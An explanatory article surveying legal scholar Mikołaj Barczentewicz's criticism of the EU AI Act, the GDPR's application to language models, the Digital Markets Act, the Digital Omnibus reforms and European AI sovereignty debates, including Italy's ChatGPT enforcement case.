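# Mikołaj Barczentewicz's critiques of the EU AI Act and digital regulation

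## Who Barczentewicz is and which laws he writes about

Mikołaj Barczentewicz is a law scholar at the University of Surrey and a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation. He is a persistent critic of the European Union's digital laws, arguing that they reach too far or that regulators enforce them with too little regard for their drawbacks. Most of his criticism concerns three laws: the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special competition duties on the largest digital platforms. All three apply to companies that serve people in the EU from abroad, so many of the duties fall on American firms.

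### Career and affiliations

Barczentewicz received his first law degree from the University of Warsaw in 2011. According to his profile at the International Center for Law & Economics, he was a web developer before he practised EU, competition, pharmaceutical and constitutional law at the Warsaw firm Domański Zakrzewski Palinka. His Oxford doctorate in constitutional theory, finished in 2020, examined constitutional change and the "rule of recognition", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's name for the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law. He taught at Oxford before joining the University of Surrey, where he is now an associate professor and research director of the Law and Technology Hub. From 2021 to 2023 he was also a fellow at Stanford Law School, where he studied how new digital laws in Europe and the United States would affect privacy and security.

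Barczentewicz's publications listed by the University of Surrey extend beyond EU technology policy and include work on the judges of the UK Supreme Court, the Polish constitutional crisis and trading bots in crypto markets. He uses programming in some of this research. For a 2021 article on judicial review, he identified the relevant cases by computer from more than 42,000 tribunal decisions. His commentary on EU technology policy appears mostly at ICLE and on Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog. He has recently also written there about two proposals, the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict children under 15 on certain social networks, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

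Geoffrey Manne, a law professor who had worked in Microsoft's legal department, founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) in 2009, according to the NYU Review of Law & Social Change's *Geoffrey A. Manne*. ICLE is a nonprofit in Portland, Oregon, with more than eighty academic affiliates. Its approach is law and economics, which judges legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. Its mission, according to its *About Us* page, is to find efficient policies that promote consumer welfare and economic growth. Scholars of this school tend to consider first how companies will respond to a regulation and what consumers will lose if a product arrives late or not at all.

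ICLE describes itself as privately funded. It takes no government grants, does no "contract" research and has industry partners among its supporters. It does not name its donors, but InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups, found three in tax filings: the Charles Koch Institute ($592,000 in 2021), the Sarah Scaife Foundation ($125,000 in 2022) and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies ($100,000 in 2022). Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says in its note on Barczentewicz that he has consulted for companies with an interest in the DMA.

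### The AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, the Commission wanted Europe to become an AI power and saw it lagging well behind the United States and China. Public anger at technology companies had also made it impossible to ignore worries about democracy and rights, so the Act was supposed to both promote European AI and address those worries.

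It does so by sorting uses of AI according to risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk AI, which covers systems intended for use in areas the Act lists as sensitive. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter transparency duties. People should know that they are talking to a machine, and synthetic content should be marked. The Act requires almost nothing of other uses, such as spam filters.

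Hiring is on the list, so software that ranks job applications is a high-risk system. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, a company must handle risk management, data governance and documentation before it sells such a system, and must complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. After the sale, the company must keep monitoring how the software performs. Employers who use it have fewer duties, such as putting a competent person in charge of oversight. Lawyers call such rules ex ante regulation because a company must satisfy them before it sells a product or begins a practice, whereas liability arises only after someone has suffered harm. The distinction matters a great deal to Barczentewicz because ex ante duties cost money whether or not the product would ever have hurt anyone.

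A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. These models fit badly into a scheme that sorts AI by use, because their developers cannot know all the ways others will use them. Legislators added the chapter during negotiations on the 2021 proposal, which did not include it. Developers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission supervises this chapter through its AI Office, whereas national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk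 systems.

### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and is much broader than the AI Act. It covers almost anything an organisation might do with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the "controller" and has most of the duties.

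A controller may process personal data only if it has a lawful basis, and Article 6 lists six. The best known is consent. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and legitimate interests. Under legitimate interests, a company may use data for its own purpose if the use is necessary for that purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. AI developers who train models on text from the web rely heavily on this basis because they cannot ask permission from everyone the text mentions. Article 9 forbids the use of "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies.

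So the employer with the ranking software needs a lawful basis for feeding applications into it, and also an exception if an applicant has mentioned an illness. Applicants can get a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and in some circumstances they can object to the processing or have the data erased. Article 22 also restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. These rules apply alongside the AI Act, whether or not it classes the software as high-risk.

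Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that investigates complaints and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has constitutional standing, protects privacy in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 8 also requires that an independent authority oversee compliance, so any change to who enforces the GDPR must also satisfy the Charter.

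The national authorities agree on common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board can settle disputes among them with binding decisions, but far more often it issues guidelines and opinions, including a 2024 opinion on AI models. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) stresses that the courts treat binding decisions and opinions very differently. The EU's highest court confirmed in February 2026, in a case brought by WhatsApp, that companies can challenge the Board's binding decisions. But the General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to an opinion because opinions have no binding legal effect; Meta's appeal was still pending in June. Companies still follow the opinions closely because the authorities that wrote them also impose the fines.

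An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, governs cookies and other access to people's devices. Europe's consent banners come from there.

### The Digital Markets Act and two neighbouring laws

Competition law normally works case by case and after the event. An authority has to show that a company dominates a market and has abused its position, and the litigation can last a decade. Under the DMA, the Commission instead designates certain companies as gatekeepers because they control an important route between businesses and their customers. These companies then have a fixed set of duties, and the Commission doesn't have to prove harm in each case.

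Designation depends mainly on size. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a "core platform service" with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Core platform services include search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are all gatekeepers. The small firm with the ranking software falls far below the thresholds and has no duties under the DMA, though it might well benefit from the duties placed on gatekeepers.

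A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent, and it may not rank its own products above rivals' products. It must let people install apps from outside its own store. In certain cases it must also let rivals' products connect to its services or devices, which is known as an interoperability mandate. The Commission can specify what a particular company must do to comply, and it can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

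The Digital Services Act, which the EU passed alongside the DMA, requires online platforms to act against illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they pose to society and give approved researchers access to data. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful material. The communications regulator Ofcom oversees compliance.

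### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU digital law. It would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the AI Act and the Data Act, a law on access to data from connected devices. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The AI and data proposals have since proceeded separately.

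The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for systems in the listed areas were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027, which gives the seller of the ranking software sixteen more months. Duties for AI inside regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and gives companies more room to use sensitive data to look for bias in their systems.

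The data part is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that information counts as personal only for an organisation that can realistically identify the person behind it. It also wanted to confirm legitimate interests as a basis for developing AI. On 21 October 2026 the member states announced their common position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they would keep the present definition of personal data and clarify "pseudonymisation", the replacement of names and other direct identifiers with substitutes. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, adds that they aim to streamline the rules for AI training. The European Parliament has to settle its own position before the final negotiations. By July its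 members had filed more than 1,000 amendments, and Barczentewicz (2026), in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, thought a vote before February 2027 unlikely. The Parliament's talks have since run into a dispute inside its largest party group, the centre-right EPP, and paused, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

The package may affect even the DMA, which it does not amend directly. The DMA takes many of its definitions from other EU laws, and ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Commission intends to repeal one of those laws, a regulation on how platforms treat their business users.

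Commentators disagree about whether all this amounts to simplification. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, distinguish purely administrative changes from those that alter the substance of the law. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* is more critical. It argues that many of the amendments will probably clarify nothing, that the projected savings rest on a one-sided calculation, and that looser rules may do little for European firms in markets that foreign companies dominate. Barczentewicz, by contrast, wants the reform to go further, above all on enforcement.

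### Three questions

Barczentewicz's objections to these laws center on three questions, one of which is what a law covers. Duties that make sense for a dangerous system are wasted on a harmless one, so definitions matter a great deal. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) objected that the draft AI Act defined AI broadly enough to cover a wide range of software.

In *A serious target for improving EU regulation*, Barczentewicz argues that the GDPR gave data protection authorities sweeping powers without a matching duty to consider how their decisions affect the economy or other rights, such as free expression. At that point he blamed the way regulators applied the GDPR's main provisions, not the provisions themselves. He has since begun to favour changing the text as well. In *GDPR reform*, he likes the idea of dropping the lawful-basis requirement altogether, if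 he has understood the proposal correctly.

Barczentewicz also writes about the harm that laws do unintentionally. *Privacy and Security Implications of Regulation of Digital Services in the EU* (Barczentewicz, 2022) argues that laws meant to improve privacy and security often fail, so laws with other aims should at least not make them worse. He thought the drafts of the DMA and the Digital Services Act failed to meet even this standard. For example, a platform that must open itself to competitors may find it harder to keep out a fraudster who poses as one.

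## The AI Act: what it covers and what it costs

Barczentewicz and Benjamin Mueller, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, made their case against the AI Act in a report the think tank published in December 2021, eight months after the Commission proposed the Act. They argued that the Commission's definition of AI covered nearly all software, so the duties for high-risk systems would apply to trivial tools as well as dangerous ones. They also argued that complying with those duties would cost enough to keep small firms out of the regulated market. Legislators later rewrote the definition, so the argument about trivial tools is much weaker against the adopted Act. The argument about cost does not depend only on trivial tools, and it is harder to settle.

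### A definition that covered almost everything

Under the proposal, software counted as an AI system if its developer had used a technique listed in Annex I and it generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought the condition about outputs excluded almost nothing, since only software that no human had designed or that produced no output would fail it. The list of techniques included machine learning, but also "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. They argued that the list didn't narrow the definition much either, since all software is logic-based in some sense and even a basic linear regression is a statistical method.

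Others read the text the same way. Clifford Chance's *The new EU regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021) warned that the definition of AI could capture almost any software a business uses. According to Agence Europe, several member states later found a revised draft "too broad and ambiguous" to separate AI from conventional software.

The report gives five examples of simple tools that would become high-risk: a school's admissions spreadsheet, a recruitment website that tells applicants they lack a required licence, a search tool for a bank's call centre, a chatbot that guides people around a government website, and a city's road-pricing system. The school and the recruitment website are good examples. The other three are doubtful even under the 2021 proposal, because Annex III, its list of high-risk areas, covered particular uses rather than whole sectors. The financial use it listed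 was assessing creditworthiness, which a tool for finding a customer's file does not do. The public-service use was deciding who is eligible for benefits and services, which a chatbot that points people to the right page does not do either. For road traffic, it listed safety components, which might include the part of the city's system that controls traffic lights but probably not the part that sets prices. The report's claim that the high-risk label would affect about a third of the European economy has the same weakness, because it counts whole sectors in which only some software would be high-risk.

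### The admissions spreadsheet under two texts

In the school example, an Excel macro compares each applicant's postcode with a column of postcodes in the school's catchment area. Under the 2021 proposal, the macro applies a logical rule and produces an output, so on a literal reading it is an AI system. It is also high-risk, because Annex III listed systems for determining access to educational institutions. Barczentewicz (2022), in *EU’s Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed*, wrote that the school would then need a quality management system, technical documentation, logs, a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity and an entry in an EU database. Nothing in the proposal's text clearly exempted the school, though the Commission surely never had such a macro in mind.

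The member states' first attempt to fix this, in November 2021, did not satisfy him. It required a system to use "learning, reasoning or modeling" but did not change the list of techniques, and he thought "reasoning" could still describe any program. The Council went further in December 2022 with a common position that, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, was meant to distinguish AI more clearly from simpler software. Deloitte's *Key developments proposed for the EU AI Act* notes that the position also introduced exceptions to the high-risk categories.

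The adopted Act keeps both changes in a different form. Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that merely execute rules defined solely by people. The school's macro is such a system, because someone at the school wrote the rule and Excel applies it. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also give ordinary spreadsheet software without AI features as an example of what the definition excludes. The school therefore has no duties under the Act, and the recruitment website with its licence check very probably has none either.

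Suppose instead that the school buys software that learned from past admissions which applicants tend to do well, and ranks new ones accordingly. This is an AI system, and admissions are still on the list. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as finding duplicate applications. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, and predicting how well a child will do is profiling. The ranking software is therefore high-risk, as most people would probably expect.

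The new definition protects the school, whereas the exemption might not have covered the macro itself. A postcode check is a narrow task, but it can decide whether a child gets a place, and a system that materially influences a decision may not qualify for the exemption.

That answers Barczentewicz's objection about the spreadsheet, but only partly his objection about legal certainty. He had predicted that developers would need expensive advice just to find out whether the law applied to them, and some still will. Recital 12 keeps logic- and knowledge-based approaches within the definition if they infer something from encoded knowledge, and the guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so they cannot settle where the line falls between those systems and the macro. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must also document its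 reasons.

The adopted text is broader than Barczentewicz and Mueller asked for. One alternative they offered would have limited the law to "black-box" machine learning, whose outputs people cannot understand or trace. They conceded that this would penalise systems that are reliable but hard to explain. It would also have left out transparent formulas that treat people unfairly. Their other alternative would have defined AI by what a system can do. Their sample wording covered systems that autonomously make decisions affecting users' "physical welfare", which would leave out hiring, admissions and credit. But they also wrote that the law should apply to systems that learn, adapt and make judgements such as assessing a job application.

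Some of their opponents wanted the broad definition because simple systems, such as an unfair scoring formula, can also do harm. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, argued that narrowing the definition would turn the Act into "a paper tiger". Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name*, also favoured a broad definition that leaves no technique out, and wanted an AI Office with wide discretion to tailor the rules to each sector. This might well have spared the school, but only through a regulator's decision, and Barczentewicz and Mueller saw such discretion as a burden in itself. They argued that if officials can later move a use into the high-risk category, a prudent company has to prepare for that whatever category the use is in today.

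Barczentewicz had similar worries about the Act's outright bans. ICLE (2022) summarises a brief in which he warned that the ban on social scoring could outlaw the risk scores that lenders and insurers use. He also said of the ban on "subliminal techniques" that its drafters "may be conflating science and science fiction". The Council then extended the social scoring ban to private companies, which made his warning more relevant. The adopted wording limits that ban to scores that lead to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. The Act also lists credit scoring as high-risk, which would make little sense if the Act banned it. The adopted text still uses the term "subliminal techniques".

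### What compliance costs

The two main figures in the cost argument come from an earlier paper by Mueller. They are €400,000, the most a company might pay to build a quality management system from scratch, and more than €30 billion, the total cost to the European economy over five years.

The Commission and several academics objected to the total. Barczentewicz and Mueller cite one of the replies, a working paper by Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson (2021), *What Costs Should We Expect from the EU's AI Act?* The critics mainly objected that Mueller had applied the cost of high-risk compliance far too widely, since only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. They also argued that few companies would start from nothing, because many already had quality systems to satisfy other product laws.

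Barczentewicz and Mueller correctly answered that nobody had produced evidence for the 10%. The Commission's own supporting study called it an assumption and added that "the actual proportion is unknown". The study's figure also referred to 10% of AI investment, not 10% of systems. But the lack of evidence for 10% does not show that the true figure is higher, and they offered no estimate of their own. Much of their case for a higher figure rested on the breadth of the original definition, which has since been dropped.

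Their answer on quality systems is better. Established manufacturers may already have such systems, but new companies do not, and new companies were supposed to be the main reason for promoting AI. Some companies interviewed for the Commission's study said they might avoid building regulated systems. If they did, the lost products would be part of the Act's cost. A survey of existing firms would miss these losses, but so would almost any other survey, so the claim that they would "vastly outweigh" the direct costs is very hard to check.

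The €30 billion estimate is out of date. Mueller published it in July 2021 to cover the following five years, but the high-risk duties it was based on had still not begun by the end of that period. Companies have spent money preparing, but most of the cost will come only once the delayed duties apply.

### Whether to regulate before the harm

Barczentewicz and Mueller objected to ex ante rules for a young technology, however well drafted. They argued that regulators had usually responded to problems as they appeared, and that nobody had tried rules like these. They compared the Act to writing full engine standards, road rules and driver certification in 1910. They wanted lawmakers to identify specific harms that existing law fails to address, and to regulate those. They argued that lawmakers worried about unfair hiring, for example, should strengthen oversight of hiring whether or not the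 employer uses software.

The hiring example is attractive because it treats the biased manager and the biased program alike, but the program's bias is hard to prove. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her low, let alone why, and she can't inspect it. The Act's logging and documentation duties create the records that a regulator or court would later need. Someone who wants to regulate outcomes might therefore want some of these duties too, though perhaps not all.

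The Act's history gives some support to the argument about timing. The rules as first drafted omitted general-purpose models, which turned out to be the most important AI products of the next few years. But legislators added a chapter on these models late in the process, before they adopted the Act, which is how a legislative process is supposed to work.

Smuha and Yeung, by contrast, argue that the Act gives people weak protection. They object that it borrows its design from product safety law, which suits products such as toasters and lifts better than it suits fundamental rights. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and the Act leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies. Smuha and Yeung could be right at the same time as Barczentewicz, because a company can spend a great deal on documentation without making its software any fairer.

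Barczentewicz's view of the technology has changed a good deal since 2022. That year he wrote that lawmakers were regulating for science-fiction scenarios "in a world where only weak AI exists", meaning software that merely extends what people do. He thought they should at least be able to point to quantifiable harm to consumers before intervening. Four years later, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, he warned that AI models on the level of Anthropic's Mythos could compromise computer systems on an unprecedented scale once they spread. He expected Chinese developers to match Mythos's ability to find software flaws, possibly before the end of 2026. He does not draw any conclusion about the AI Act from this, but under his 2022 test lawmakers would have to wait until such attacks had caused quantifiable harm.

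### Rules that did not exist yet

By the time the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Barczentewicz had become more cautious. In a statement published by ICLE (2024), he said it was hard to tell whether the Act would have much effect, good or bad, because so much depended on rules that nobody had yet designed. He saw "some hope" that the framework would turn out friendlier to innovation than its text suggested. He regarded privacy and copyright law as more serious obstacles for European developers.

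His prediction has held up well so far. For example, Articles 53 to 55, in the chapter on general-purpose models, state the duties in general terms. The Commission had to specify in guidelines which models count, and it chose those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, set out how developers can comply. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that independent experts wrote it with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and rightsholders. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the most advanced models.

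Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code is voluntary and, by its own terms, creates no new obligations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has funded ICLE, nevertheless called it "a disproportionate burden" in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign can prove compliance in other ways, but Mondaq notes that the Commission had announced stricter checks for them, which gives companies a reason to sign.

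The AI part of the Digital Omnibus shows even more clearly how much the 2024 text left open. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. According to the Commission's summary, the proposal would also simplify documentation for companies somewhat larger than small businesses, drop the prescribed plan for monitoring products after sale, and reduce registration for systems that are in a listed area but not high-risk. These changes target the kind of cost that Barczentewicz and Mueller complained about but keep the basic ex ante design.

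His prediction about enforcement remains open. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) set out. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the Office will regulate flexibly, as Renda and Engler wanted, or rigidly, as Barczentewicz fears.

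### Chips, power and capital

In 2026 Barczentewicz turned to what holds European AI back apart from regulation. Several European cloud companies and the French government wanted the EU to favour or require "sovereign" providers, which foreign governments cannot control. In *You Can't Regulate a GPU Into Existence*, published by ICLE in May, he replied that the real constraints are the supply of processors, memory, power and capital, and that much of the available capacity already has buyers.

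Barczentewicz (2026) gives the figures in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, the brief behind that post, and takes most of them from SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that studies AI hardware. Nearly all the leading AI chips depend on one generation of production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and AI was expected to take 86% of that output in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly because new cleanrooms take years to build. Renting chips is not much easier. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the hourly price of an older Nvidia chip, the H100, rose from $1.70 to $2.35, and customers had already booked all capacity due to come online before about September.

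European providers are also scarce near the top of the market. SemiAnalysis grades companies that rent out AI computing, and only three companies headquartered in the EU reach its top three grades. One of them, Nebius, was formerly part of the Russian company Yandex. In April the Commission chose four providers for a sovereign cloud contract worth up to €180 million, and only one of them reaches those grades. However, the ranking does not always reflect the quality of a company's computers. The French AI company Mistral is in the bottom category because its capacity was unavailable for testing or rent.

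Barczentewicz concludes that excluding American providers would mostly hurt Europeans, though he accepts that a European-only rule might cost little for ordinary uses. Training a large model costs about 15% more on a third-grade cluster than on a second-grade one at the same hourly price, but the difference for running a finished model is below 1%. He also doubts that the rule would keep foreign governments from obtaining data. In 2024 a Canadian court upheld an order for the French company OVHcloud to hand over customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia. An appeal was still pending in early 2026, and OVHcloud does business in Canada, so the case does not show that a purely European provider would be equally exposed.

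The Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the Act's two targets as a shortage of data centres and dependence on a few foreign cloud providers. The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, the highest of which excludes foreign-controlled providers. In ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, Barczentewicz approves of sorting services by risk. But he doubts the Commission's estimate that 10% of public-sector uses would need the top two levels, because European providers gain from pushing more work into them.

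Nine days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) describes the order as an export control on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to *The Kill Switch* (Horelli, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports renewed calls across Europe for AI that no foreign government can withdraw. PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers and industry groups wanted a stricter cloud act that also protects private operators of critical infrastructure.

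Barczentewicz drew the opposite lesson. In ICLE's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, he argues that the proposed act would not have helped, because no rule about who owns a cloud provider gives Europe access to an American model. This seems right, but the cut-off is awkward for his argument that the EU should treat allied providers differently from those of hostile states. He makes that argument partly because an American company ordered to act against an ally could be expected to "resist, litigate, appeal, and delay", but by his own account Anthropic's foreign users lost access overnight.

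His alternative is to make the dependence mutual. Europe should build enough data centres that American companies use them to serve American customers, so that a cut-off would also hurt the United States. In the meantime, Europe could run "good enough" models on its own computers for routine work. The plan requires fast permits and, above all, electricity. The Commission proposes granting data centre permits within twelve months, but Barczentewicz points out that the proposal keeps environmental review and creates no right to a grid connection, so a project with a permit could still wait years for power. Res Publica puts Europe's share of the world's large AI computing clusters at just under 5%, against roughly 74% for the United States, and says European companies pay about twice as much for electricity.

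Europe is also short of capital. In *The Care and Feeding of a European AI Unicorn*, Barczentewicz cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion. Forty of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He favours deeper capital markets and a single European company form, but thinks the Commission's proposal for such a form leaves too many gaps for national law to fill. Even with enough capital and power, Europe's data centres would need advanced chips, and the United States controls the export of those too.

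## Data protection law and language models

In June 2024, shortly before the AI Act came into force, Barczentewicz wrote that intellectual property law and privacy law were possible obstacles to AI in Europe that remained "inadequately addressed". He had named the same two in the ICLE statement that March, and has since concentrated on privacy. The GDPR is hard to apply to language models because it suits organisations that keep records about people. A bank, for example, can find a customer's file, correct it and delete it, but a language model contains no files. Its developer copies an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and training turns that text into billions of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to calculate which word is likely to come next.

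### Scraping, storage and correction

Text from the web contains many names, so copying it counts as processing personal data and requires a lawful basis. Developers usually choose legitimate interests. The hardest part is showing that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's, because someone who posted on a forum in 2009 would hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. In May 2024 an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT wrote that safeguards could help developers pass this balancing test. According to Mondaq, its examples include leaving out public social media profiles and deleting or anonymising personal data.

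Sensitive data is a bigger problem because Article 9 contains no general balancing test. The developer needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the information. Neither of these covers a blog post about a neighbour's illness. In *Leaked GDPR reform*, Barczentewicz points out that developers already try to filter out such data, but that no filter catches all of it and even deleting it might count as processing. He argues that requiring consent from everyone whose sensitive data appears in the training text would in effect ban the development of large language models.

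Regulators also disagree about whether the finished model contains personal data. In its July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that it does not, so merely storing a model is not processing personal data. The Danish authority took a similar view. If they are right, according to lawyers at MoFo (2024), people cannot exercise their data protection rights against the model itself, and a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the GDPR in training it. The Swiss law firm VISCHER disagrees with Hamburg but also rejects the view that every language model is subject to data protection law. A middle position seems sensible, because a model that reliably gives a politician's date of birth has retained that fact in some form, whereas one that invents a date for an unknown person has not.

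Language models also raise data protection problems when they invent facts about people. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for a person and that OpenAI could not correct it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right of access to it, as datenschutz notizen explains. Removing a web page from the training data would not change a model OpenAI had already trained, and retraining for each request would be extremely expensive. A filter could block answers about the person, but it might also block true ones. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf told Fortune (2024) that a system that cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. She has a good case on a literal reading of the accuracy principle, but few language models could meet that standard.

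### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The bug prompted the order, but Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy*, reports that the grounds included false statements about people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no lawful basis for training on personal data and did not tell people about it. According to DataGuidance (2023), it found that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the company's terms required them to be at least 13.

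On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to inform people, introduce age checks and run a publicity campaign. It also had to base its training on consent or legitimate interests, as Reed Smith describes. The service returned on 28 April, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice and given people a way to keep their data out of training.

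On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not identified a lawful basis before it started training, had informed people poorly, had no age checks and had not run the required campaign. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), OpenAI had also failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante, although it affected 440 Italian users. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign in the press, on radio and television, and online. The fine took account of OpenAI's cooperation, according to the Garante's press release, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024).

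The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, a year after suspending the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company answers to the authority of the country where it has its main EU office for cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante sent the Irish authority the breaches that might still be continuing and kept those it considered finished. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case, because it had not yet reached a final decision.

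The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not rule on the other nine. PPC Land notes that this leaves open whether the training was lawful. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that Ireland may have no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had an office there, in which case no authority can punish them. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

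The case gives Barczentewicz's criticism some support. Three years of proceedings produced no judgment on whether a company may train a language model on web data. The judge also relied heavily on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she called authoritative guidance although it is not a primary source of EU law. This fits his complaint that the Board's opinions work as law in practice.

The case is much weaker evidence that the GDPR threatens AI companies with ruinous fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that Italy's was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, and it was overturned. Pressure without fines has had more effect. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. X agreed to stop using such posts for its chatbot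 Grok after the Irish authority took it to court.

### The EDPB's opinion of December 2024

The Irish authority's talks with Meta also led it to ask the EDPB for a common position, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. The Board rejected the Hamburg view on anonymity. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it is insignificant and users are very unlikely to obtain the data through their prompts, even by accident. Authorities have to assess this case by case, considering all the means someone would be reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer therefore needs documents showing how it selected its training data and how well the model resists attempts to extract personal data.

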